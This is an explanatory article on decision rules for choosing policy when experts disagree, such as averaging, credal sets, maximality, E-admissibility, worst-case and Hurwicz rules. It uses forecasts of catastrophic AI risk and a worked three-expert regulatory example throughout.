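# How to decide when experts will not agree: decision rules for divergent expert judgments

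## What the decision maker faces when experts will not agree

Decision making under expert disagreement is the problem of choosing an action when qualified advisers have seen the same evidence and heard each other's arguments but still give estimates that favour different actions. Central banks face this problem when rival models of the economy point to different interest rates, and governments face it over climate change, new technologies and other hazards with few past cases to learn from. Decision theorists, economists and policy analysts have proposed various rules for such choices. Some combine the experts' estimates into one figure, while others keep the estimates separate and look for an action that is tolerable under all of them.

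Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is a hard case because serious estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and governments have to act long before anyone can know who was right.

### Probability and expected value

An insurer can put a driver's yearly chance of an accident at 4% by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can do this for human extinction caused by AI because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the event has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to work out a rate. A figure of 5% for such an event is a degree of belief. The person who gives it thinks the event is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which five of the 100 balls are red.

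The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the value of the first outcome, p₁ is its probability if the decision maker takes the option, and so on through all n outcomes. When the outcomes are losses, the same sum gives the expected loss. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value or the lowest expected loss. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 units has an expected loss of 50, so a precaution that removed that chance would be worth up to 50 units. This method needs a single probability for each outcome, but three advisers may give the decision maker three different probabilities for the same outcome.

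More evidence does not always bring experts closer together. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief, multiplies a person's prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two experts put the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.1% and 20%, and agree that a new finding is four times as probable if AI will cause one as if it will not. The first should move to about 0.4% and the second to 50%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same finding, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

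The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from identical degrees of belief ("priors") and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which sets out the theorem, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. So when experts still disagree after sharing their evidence, they may have started from different priors, failed to convey all they knew, or reasoned badly, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

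### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large test of whether argument can reduce such disagreement. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 people took part, roughly half of them experts and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams through four stages and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

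The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. According to quartiles cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher.

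The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that ideal Bayesian reasoners should have changed their views more over four months of discussion. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

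The institute's second study is good evidence that a gap between two sides can survive long and competent argument. Some participants in the first study had complained of slow comment threads and hastily written notes, so a simpler explanation for the gap was that the two sides had never properly engaged. The institute therefore ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read material, discussed it online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose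 from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even that small movement owed little to debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The study doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the institute picked people for their opposed views.

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated the AI progress that followed. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, accuracy had no significant correlation with estimates of risk by 2100, so a decision maker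 cannot choose between the long-range views by following the better short-range forecasters.

The institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* with 339 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, which used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These medians don't show how much the panel's members disagree. Outside the panel, estimates vary widely. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute compared the panel's figure of 2% by 2050 with the 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei,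 head of Anthropic. In September 2026, CBS News reported another high estimate from the same company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

### Facts, models and values

Before treating two estimates as a disagreement, a decision maker has to check that they are about the same event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%. The standing panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%. Most of that gap may well come from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, roughly one eight-thousandth of humanity, or more than $100 billion in losses.

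Genuine disagreements differ in what would resolve them. When experts disagree about facts, they expect different observations, and in time one side turns out to be closer to the truth. For example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%.

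In a dispute about models, experts disagree about which causes matter and how they produce the outcome, though they may well agree on the starting conditions. Both groups in the 2023 study thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the record of what happened to large mammals on most continents once humans arrived. New facts can inform a dispute like this, but only slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the gap was unrelated to the indicators they examined that would resolve by 2030.

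Other disputes are about values, such as how bad an outcome would be or how much people should give up to avoid it. Two ministers may agree that a risk is 5% and still disagree on whether halving it is worth a year of lost economic growth. Neither new observations nor a better forecast will settle that disagreement.

People also sometimes disagree about the probability but agree about what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Hadshar reports that when the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Differing estimates are a problem for a decision maker only when the best option changes somewhere between them.

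### Three experts and three policies

In an invented example, a government has three policies to choose from and three experts to advise it. An AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Expert A estimates that the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing is 0.1%, Expert B 5% and Expert C 20%. "No new rules" costs nothing and leaves the probability unchanged. "Mandatory safeguards" cost 10 units and halve the probability. A "moratorium" on developing the most capable systems costs 60 units and cuts the probability by 90%. The experts accept all the costs and effects and dispute only the probability. Real disputes are rarely this simple, but limiting the example to one disagreement makes its effect easier to see.

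If p is the probability of catastrophe without new rules, the expected losses are:

- no new rules: 1,000p
- mandatory safeguards: 10 + 500p
- moratorium: 60 + 100p

Putting in each expert's figure gives this table, with the lowest loss in each column in bold.

| Policy | Expert A (0.1%) | Expert B (5%) | Expert C (20%) | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | **1** | 50 | 200 | 83.7 |
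| Mandatory safeguards | 10.5 | **35** | 110 | **51.8** |
| Moratorium | 60.1 | 65 | **80** | 68.4 |

Each expert favours a different policy, though none has made an arithmetic mistake. Adding no rules and requiring safeguards have the same expected loss when 1,000p = 10 + 500p, or p = 2%. Safeguards and the moratorium have the same expected loss when 10 + 500p = 60 + 100p, or p = 12.5%. The government should therefore add no rules below 2%, require safeguards between 2% and 12.5%, and impose the moratorium above 12.5%. Much of what experts argue about does not affect this choice. Expert B could move from 5% to 3% or 12% and give the same advice, and Expert A's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing Expert A's advice.

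The simplest way to combine the three experts' judgments is to weight them equally. The average expected losses are then 83.7 for no new rules, 51.8 for safeguards and 68.4 for the moratorium, so safeguards have the lowest. Averaging the probabilities first also favors safeguards, since the mean of the three estimates is about 8.4%, well inside the range where safeguards do best. Equal weighting is the baseline for judging more elaborate rules, and there are serious arguments for using it alone.

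But the average hides the experts' disagreement. Three experts who all said 8.4% would produce the same last column, and all three would back safeguards. In the example, two of the three think safeguards are the wrong choice, one because they are unnecessary and the other because they are too weak. The mean also depends heavily on the highest estimate. Expert C's estimate accounts for about four fifths of it, and if C said 33% instead of 20%, the mean would rise to 12.7% and the answer would switch to a moratorium, even though A and B had not changed their estimates.

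The decision can also depend on whether the experts' answers are summarised by their mean or their median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. With the invented costs above, the median would favour safeguards and the mean a moratorium.

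A single figure can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One face definitely has a star, and three others may or may not. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and a decision maker who hears only one of those numbers doesn't learn how wide the range is.

Some critics conclude that such estimates should not guide policy. A government that distrusts the average but still wants to use the estimates can consider all three probabilities and discard only the options that do badly under every one. It can then rank the remaining options by how they do under the most pessimistic expert's estimate, by how much it might regret each choice, or by a rule with an adjustable degree of caution. It may be able to avoid a single, final commitment by adopting a plan that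 changes as events unfold or by splitting its resources among the rival views. It can also pay for research before it acts. It should also ask whether Expert C really believes 20% or chose the number to sway the decision.

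## Turning the estimates into a set of probabilities and discarding options

A decision maker who does not want to average the experts' estimates can keep them in a set of probabilities. This set, also called a credal set or imprecise probabilities, contains every probability distribution the decision maker has not ruled out. A distribution gives a probability to each possible outcome. The government in the example faces only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, so a single number, p, determines the distribution, and the set is a collection of values of p. The government can then discard any policy that does worse than another policy under every value in the set. How many policies it can discard depends on how it built the set.

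### Building the set

The most literal set has one distribution per expert, here 0.1%, 5% and 20%. A wider set also includes every weighted average of the experts' distributions. Each expert gets a weight λ, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1:

p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃

As the weights vary, p takes every value from 0.1% to 20%.

In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) justify including averages by noting that a weight can represent the probability that a given expert is right. A minister who thinks that either Expert A or Expert C is right, with even chances, should put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, although neither expert believes that figure. But an average can conflict with something all the experts accept. Suppose one engineer gives each of two dams a 10% chance of failing, another gives each a 90% chance, and both think the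 failures are independent. The average chance of failure is 50% for each dam, but the average chance that both fail is 41%, not the 25% that independence would imply. Anyone who adopts the average has to treat the failures as linked, which both engineers deny.

A set that includes every average also doesn't reflect how many experts hold each view. The set runs from 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts put a probability at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, or nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. Crès and colleagues therefore suggest a narrower set that uses only some of the possible weightings. The government might, for instance, give each of its three experts a weight of at least 20%. No expert could then have more than 60%, and the set would shrink to values between 5.1% and 13.0%.

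The government's choice of experts matters as much as how it weights them. If three careful experts had estimated 3%, 5% and 8%, safeguards would beat both other policies under every estimate, which would settle the decision. A fourth adviser who said 20% would make the moratorium a viable option again, even if that adviser had misread the question and estimated the chance of any serious accident. Adding a distribution can restore an option but never eliminate one, so careless estimates make the set less useful without making any option better. The government should check that all the estimates concern the same event, cover the same period and assume no new rules. Excluding experts is also risky, since Expert C's estimate is the only one that supports a moratorium. It is safer to set the criteria for inclusion before seeing any estimates.

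A poor forecast is a reason to reduce an expert's weight. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines that Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, but not how bad it is. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. A decision maker who sees only these new opinions might weight them equally, but the old opinions show that Alice thought any outbreak unlikely. If the two began with equal weights, Bayes's theorem now gives Alice a weight of 1/11 and Bob 10/11. So far, this method gives little reason to reweight experts on AI risk, because neither side's short-range forecasts were more accurate in the 2022 tournament.

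Some experts will not commit themselves to a single figure and give a set of their own. Crès and colleagues prove a result for experts who judge each option by its lowest expected value over their own sets, when the decision maker judges options in the same cautious way and everyone values outcomes alike. They add a strengthened unanimity condition. If every expert rates an option at least as highly as a particular weighted average of their ratings of some other options, the decision maker must do so too. This condition holds exactly when the decision maker's set has the form

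C₀ = {λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ in Λ, pᵢ in Cᵢ}

Here Cᵢ is expert i's set and Λ is the set of weightings the decision maker allows. To build C₀, the decision maker takes one distribution from each expert, averages them with an allowed weighting, and repeats this for every combination of distributions and weightings.

This result is useful in practice because the decision maker needs only each expert's final valuation of an option, not the whole set of probabilities behind it. Suppose A now says 0.05% to 0.2%, B says 2% to 8% and C says 10% to 30%. Their highest expected losses from safeguards are 11, 50 and 160. If each expert must have a weight of at least 20%, the least favourable average is 0.6 × 160 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 11 = 108.2. The government would get the same figure by first averaging the highest probabilities with the same weights, which gives 19.64%, and then calculating the loss.

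The condition also rules out keeping only the probabilities that every expert accepts. If one expert says "at least 1/2" and another says "at most 1/2", the only value both accept is 1/2, so two vague opinions would produce a precise one. But the theorem doesn't specify Λ. The decision maker has to choose it by judging how reliable the experts are and how cautious to be.

### Conflict and vagueness

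Two precise experts who disagree can produce the same range as two vague experts who agree. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2009) illustrates this with two climate experts who estimate how often winters will be snowy over the next thirty years, which matters to ski resort investors.

| Situation | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the estimates or midpoints | Combined range |
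|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 only |
| Conflict | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Vagueness | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |

An investor cannot tell conflict from agreement using only the average of the experts' answers, or from vagueness using only their combined range. Gajdos and Vergnaud therefore propose a rule that keeps the answers separate and measures the investor's caution with two numbers between 0 and 1: α for dislike of conflict and θ for dislike of vagueness. If the resort earns 1 in a snowy winter and nothing otherwise, the rule values it at 1/2 − α/4 when the experts conflict and at 1/2 − θ/4 when they are vague. An investor whose α is larger than θ would therefore prefer the vague experts.

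It is reasonable to treat conflict between precise experts differently from agreement on a wide range. When precise experts conflict, at least one of them has probably made a mistake that somebody could find, whereas experts who agree on a wide range may simply have thin evidence. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more again when the uncertainty came from conflict rather than vagueness.

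A later American experiment found a weaker pattern. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurance professionals to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from flood, hurricane or fire. Two modelling firms either agreed that the yearly probability was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2% (vagueness), or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2% (conflict). Compared with the price at an agreed 1%, average one-year premiums were 25% higher under vagueness and 30% higher under conflict, but the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. For fire, premiums were 8.3% lower under conflict than under vagueness.

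Some of the extra charge may come from averaging the estimates rather than from dislike of uncertainty. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would also charge 25% more than at 1%. But median premiums rose by at least 50%, more than averaging alone can explain. When the modelling firms' estimates for fire conflicted, 44% of insurers agreed that at least one firm had not done its work well, compared with 15% when the firms agreed on 1%. For flood and hurricane, the difference was not significant.

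Outside the insurance business, the results are mixed. *Insurance demand under ambiguity and conflict for extreme risks* (Dupont-Courtade, 2012) describes a representative French survey in which people were willing to pay more for cover under conflict than under vagueness. But they would pay the most when the probability was precise, partly because they doubted that insurers would pay out in unclear cases.

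Sixty-one engineering postgraduates in Paris considered a hypothetical chance of losing €1,000. When two experts agreed that the probability was 10%, the students considered the gamble as bad, on average, as a certain loss of €146. That figure was higher, at €221, when both experts said "between 0% and 20%", and lower, at €102, when one said 0% and the other 20%. The students may have given extra weight to the expert who was certain that there would be no loss. A follow-up with students in Rotterdam gave this explanation some support, but the shift in their stated beliefs was small. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, their average estimate was 91%, just above the midpoint of 90%. People often distinguish conflict between experts from vagueness, but neither consistently worries them more, and the experiments don't establish how a decision maker should treat either.

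### Three tests for discarding options

With the set in place, the decision maker can look for options to discard. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several tests, of which three matter here. In terms of expected losses they are:

- **Interval dominance:** discard an option if its lowest expected loss in the set is higher than the highest expected loss of some rival.
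- **Maximality:** discard an option if some single rival has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. The options that remain are undominated.
- **E-admissibility:** discard an option unless it has the lowest expected loss, alone or tied, under at least one distribution in the set.

Each test is at least as strict as the one above it. Interval dominance is quick to apply but weak, because it compares one option's expected loss under one expert's figure with a rival's under another's. Suppose officials propose a fourth policy that adds duplicate paperwork to the same safeguards, costing 5 units and achieving nothing. Its expected losses are 15.5, 40 and 115 under the three experts. Interval dominance keeps it, because 15.5 is below the highest expected loss of every other policy. Maximality discards it, because the safeguards alone have an expected loss 5 units lower whichever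 expert is right.

Troffaes uses bets on a coin to show that maximality and E-admissibility can keep different options. The chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%, and the gambler can choose from six bets. Interval dominance keeps five of them, maximality keeps four and E-admissibility keeps three. The bet that maximality keeps but E-admissibility discards pays 2.35 whichever side lands. No other single bet has a higher expected payoff across the whole range, but at every chance of heads at least one of them does. The gambler can also improve on it by picking at random between two of the others. One pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the other pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Picking the first with a 20% chance and the second with an 80% chance gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This counts against maximality, because it keeps a bet that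 has a lower expected payoff than a lottery over the others, whatever the chance of heads.

None of the tests removes any of the three original policies. Each policy is best under one expert's estimate, so all three are E-admissible and therefore also pass the weaker tests. The government has learned only that its choice depends on which expert it believes.

The tests disagree if Expert B leaves the panel:

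| Policy | Expert A (0.1%) | Expert C (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | **1** | 200 |
| Mandatory safeguards | 10.5 | 110 |
| Moratorium | 60.1 | **80** |

Safeguards are now best under neither expert's estimate, so they are not E-admissible if the set contains only these two estimates. They are still undominated, because adding no rules is far worse under C's estimate and the moratorium is far worse under A's. If the government also admits weighted averages of the two estimates, safeguards become E-admissible again, because they have the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 2% and 12.5%. The average falls in that range when Expert C's weight is between about 10% and 62%.

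The objection from lotteries does not apply to safeguards here, because no lottery between the other two policies can beat them on both A's and C's figures. It would have to choose "no new rules" at least 84% of the time to beat safeguards on A's figure, but at most 25% of the time to beat them on C's. A government that uses only the experts' own figures should therefore use maximality to discard options, since E-admissibility would discard a sensible compromise just because nobody on the panel holds a middle view. If the government also admits averages of those figures, E-admissibility is the better test.

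### When many options survive

The government in the example still has three policies to choose from, and in larger problems the tests may discard almost nothing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrates this difficulty with a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. To someone who wants to do the most good, the Against Malaria Foundation looks like the clear choice.

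Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that it is not. The effects of a donation continue for as long as there are people, so most of the difference between the two gifts lies in the far future. Saving lives may make the future population larger or smaller, and it is unclear which would be better. Mogensen thinks such evidence does not justify precise probabilities. A set of distributions that reflects this evidence will include some under which the bed nets do more good and others under which they do less. Since neither charity is better under every distribution, maximality permits a donation to either. E-admissibility gives the same answer, because the two tests agree whenever there are two options. Mogensen offers this as a challenge to people who rank charities by their effects, and does not claim that nobody can meet it.

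One reply is that effects nobody can foresee probably cancel out. This is plausible for pure accidents, such as which strangers will meet because a van was late, but less so for population growth, where there are specific arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Another reply is to estimate the total effect of each option and choose the one with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) reports that the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. The dispute is about whether a best guess is still worth following when the person making it can hardly defend it against quite different guesses.

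Defenders of maximality can also accept the conclusion. They argue that if the evidence favours neither option, a rule that picked one would impose a preference without grounds. The decision maker may then choose on other grounds, such as fairness or what voters want. This can go wrong when choices come in sequence. Suppose the government imposes the moratorium, spends 30 of the 60 units, and then repeals it before it has reduced the risk. The tests permit the first step because the moratorium is best on C's estimate. They also permit the repeal because, on A's estimate, the remaining 30 units would be wasted. Yet the two steps together cost 30 units more than never acting, whichever expert is right. The philosopher Adam Elga has raised the related objection that using sets of probabilities at all lets a person turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. A government can avoid the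 loss in this example by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, but the tests may still leave several plans.

Another option is to try to narrow the set. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) observes that people are more confident in wide ranges than in narrow ones. Someone might be fully confident that a probability is at least 55%, fairly confident that it is at least 60%, and only half confident that it is at least 65%. Nau therefore replaces the single set with a series of nested sets and ranks options by how close each comes to being the best.

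The government could do something similar with the minimum weight it gives each expert. With equal weights, only safeguards remain. As the minimum falls, the set of probabilities widens. The moratorium returns at about 21%, and "no new rules" returns at just under 8%. On this measure, safeguards come first, the moratorium second and "no new rules" last. However, this ranking depends on starting from equal weights, and a government that trusted Expert A most would get a different one. The experts' evidence also doesn't determine what the minimum should be. A minister who wants no new rules can defend a minimum of 5%, which keeps all three policies available, about as well as a colleague can defend 10%.

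## Choosing by the most pessimistic expert

A government that cannot discard any of its three policies still has to choose one. Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin expected utility, it rates each policy by the most pessimistic expert estimate for that policy, then picks the policy with the best rating. The rule grew out of an observation about how people bet when they do not know the odds.

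### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colours match. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they preferred to bet on the known urn. No probabilities fit these preferences, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn must think black has more than an even chance there, and should prefer to bet on black from that urn.

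Ellsberg's second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Together these choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. Under this principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV. Apart from yellow, III is identical to I and IV to II, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

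Ellsberg's explanation was that people dislike ambiguity, which he expected to be high where information is scarce or opinions conflict. Many still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls, accepting slightly worse odds to avoid ambiguity. Several people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing that those choices broke the axioms.

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, later looked for the odds at which people become indifferent between the bet with known odds and the bet with unknown odds, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. So a preference for known odds can survive reflection, but it may be weaker than Ellsberg's examples suggest. That people have this preference also doesn't show that a government should.

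### From the worst outcome to the worst probability

The statistician Abraham Wald had already proposed a cautious rule for choices without probabilities, called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin cannot explain Ellsberg's results, because the worst outcome of all four bets is $0. It also favours no new rules over safeguards or a moratorium, which is strange because a moratorium would make a catastrophe ten times less likely. Maximin ignores that difference because a catastrophe remains possible under all three policies. It compares only their worst losses, which are 1,000 with no new rules, 1,010 with safeguards and 1,060 with a moratorium.

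Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became a journal article in 1989, apply the same caution to probabilities instead of outcomes. If C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is, the value of an option f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

where E_P is the expected value calculated with distribution P. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest V. This fits Ellsberg's second example. At worst, bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning and bet II has none, while bet IV has a 2/3 chance and bet III has 1/3.

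Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are standard, such as the one that rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but two are distinctive.

*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them, which can act as a hedge, is at least as good as either. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour removes the ambiguity, because it gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

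*Certainty independence* requires that a person who prefers f to g keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any option, but hedging is a good reason to reject this stronger requirement. Mixing a bet on red with a bet on black removes the ambiguity, while mixing it with another bet on red does not. A sure outcome cannot hedge anything, so mixing it in should not change the ranking.

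Certainty independence implies that multiplying all the stakes by a thousand cannot change the choice, as long as the set C stays the same. Not every cautious person will accept this. The one Ellsberg imagines, for example, would trust a best guess when betting pennies and become wary only when the stakes are high.

The theorem also infers the set C from a person's own preferences, so it doesn't show that C should contain a panel's opinions. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe a version for panels, based on earlier work by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues. If all the experts prefer one policy to another, the decision maker does too. If they disagree, the decision maker compares the most pessimistic estimates of each policy. The caution comes from a condition called default to certainty, which requires the decision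 maker to choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless every expert rates the uncertain one at least as highly. Suppose an insurer offers to bear all the government's losses for a fee of 75 units. Expert C expects safeguards to cost 110, so the government must prefer to pay the fee, even though Experts A and B expect safeguards to cost 35 or less. Anyone who finds this too cautious has a reason to reject the rule.

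Bastianello and colleagues also show that the rule can lead to inconsistent choices as news arrives. Suppose a player prefers bet IV to bet III, but will learn whether the ball is yellow before the bet pays. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the player will prefer bet III, because it wins on red, which then has at least a 1/3 chance, while bet IV wins on black, which may have no chance. So the player chooses bet IV today knowing that no news will make it look better than bet III. The researchers propose enlarging the set of probabilities by combining one expert's probabilities for the news with another's conclusions after hearing it. This restores consistency but can add probabilities that nobody holds. Here the enlarged set includes distributions under which red is almost certain, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

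### The rule applied to the three policies

When outcomes are measured as losses, the government chooses the policy whose highest expected loss is smallest. The highest expected losses are 200 for no new rules, 110 for safeguards and 80 for the moratorium, so it chooses the moratorium. The moratorium's results also depend least on which expert is right. Its expected loss varies by about 20 units across the three experts, compared with 199 for no new rules.

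All three worst figures come from Expert C, because every policy looks worse as the probability of catastrophe rises. The rule therefore selects the same policy as relying on C's estimate alone. A and B could change their estimates to anything below 20%, or leave the panel, without affecting the choice. The choice would switch to safeguards only if C's estimate fell below the 12.5% threshold.

A less severe version, which extends a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also considers the most favourable estimate. The government gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to the worst case and the rest to the best case:

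score = w × highest expected loss + (1 − w) × lowest expected loss

The policy with the lowest score wins, here in bold.

| Policy | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Score, w = 0.05 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 200 | **11.0** | 100.5 | 160.2 |
| Mandatory safeguards | 10.5 | 110 | 15.5 | **60.3** | 90.1 |
| Moratorium | 60.1 | 80 | 61.1 | 70.1 | **76.0** |

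The option of no new rules wins when w is below about 0.10, safeguards win from there up to about 0.62, and the moratorium wins above that. This gives the government a middle course, but it still ignores Expert B, whose estimate is neither the highest nor the lowest. In this example, choosing w amounts to choosing how far to believe C rather than A, and the evidence does not determine what w should be.

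Ellsberg proposed a different mixture of the worst case and the decision maker's best estimate. The weight on the best estimate, ρ, reflects the decision maker's confidence in it. If the government takes the equal-weight average as its best estimate, the rule selects safeguards when ρ is above about 0.64 and the moratorium when it is below that. Expert B's figure now affects the choice because it is included in the average.

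The government can get the same effect by keeping the worst-case rule but giving every expert a minimum weight in the set. With a minimum of 20%, the highest probability in the set is 13.0%, and the moratorium narrowly beats safeguards, by 73.0 to 75.1. With a minimum of 25%, the highest probability falls to 11.3%, and safeguards win by 66.4 to 71.3. The caution of the worst-case rule therefore depends largely on how the government built the set.

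### The precautionary principle

Governments already have a doctrine for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle, but its wording varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement goes further and calls for precautionary measures even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Neither version includes a rule for choosing between two precautions with different costs.

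Stephen Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, makes the principle more precise by limiting it to situations in which the political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable. The decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they might forgo, and face unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner later added that the threats must be realistic.

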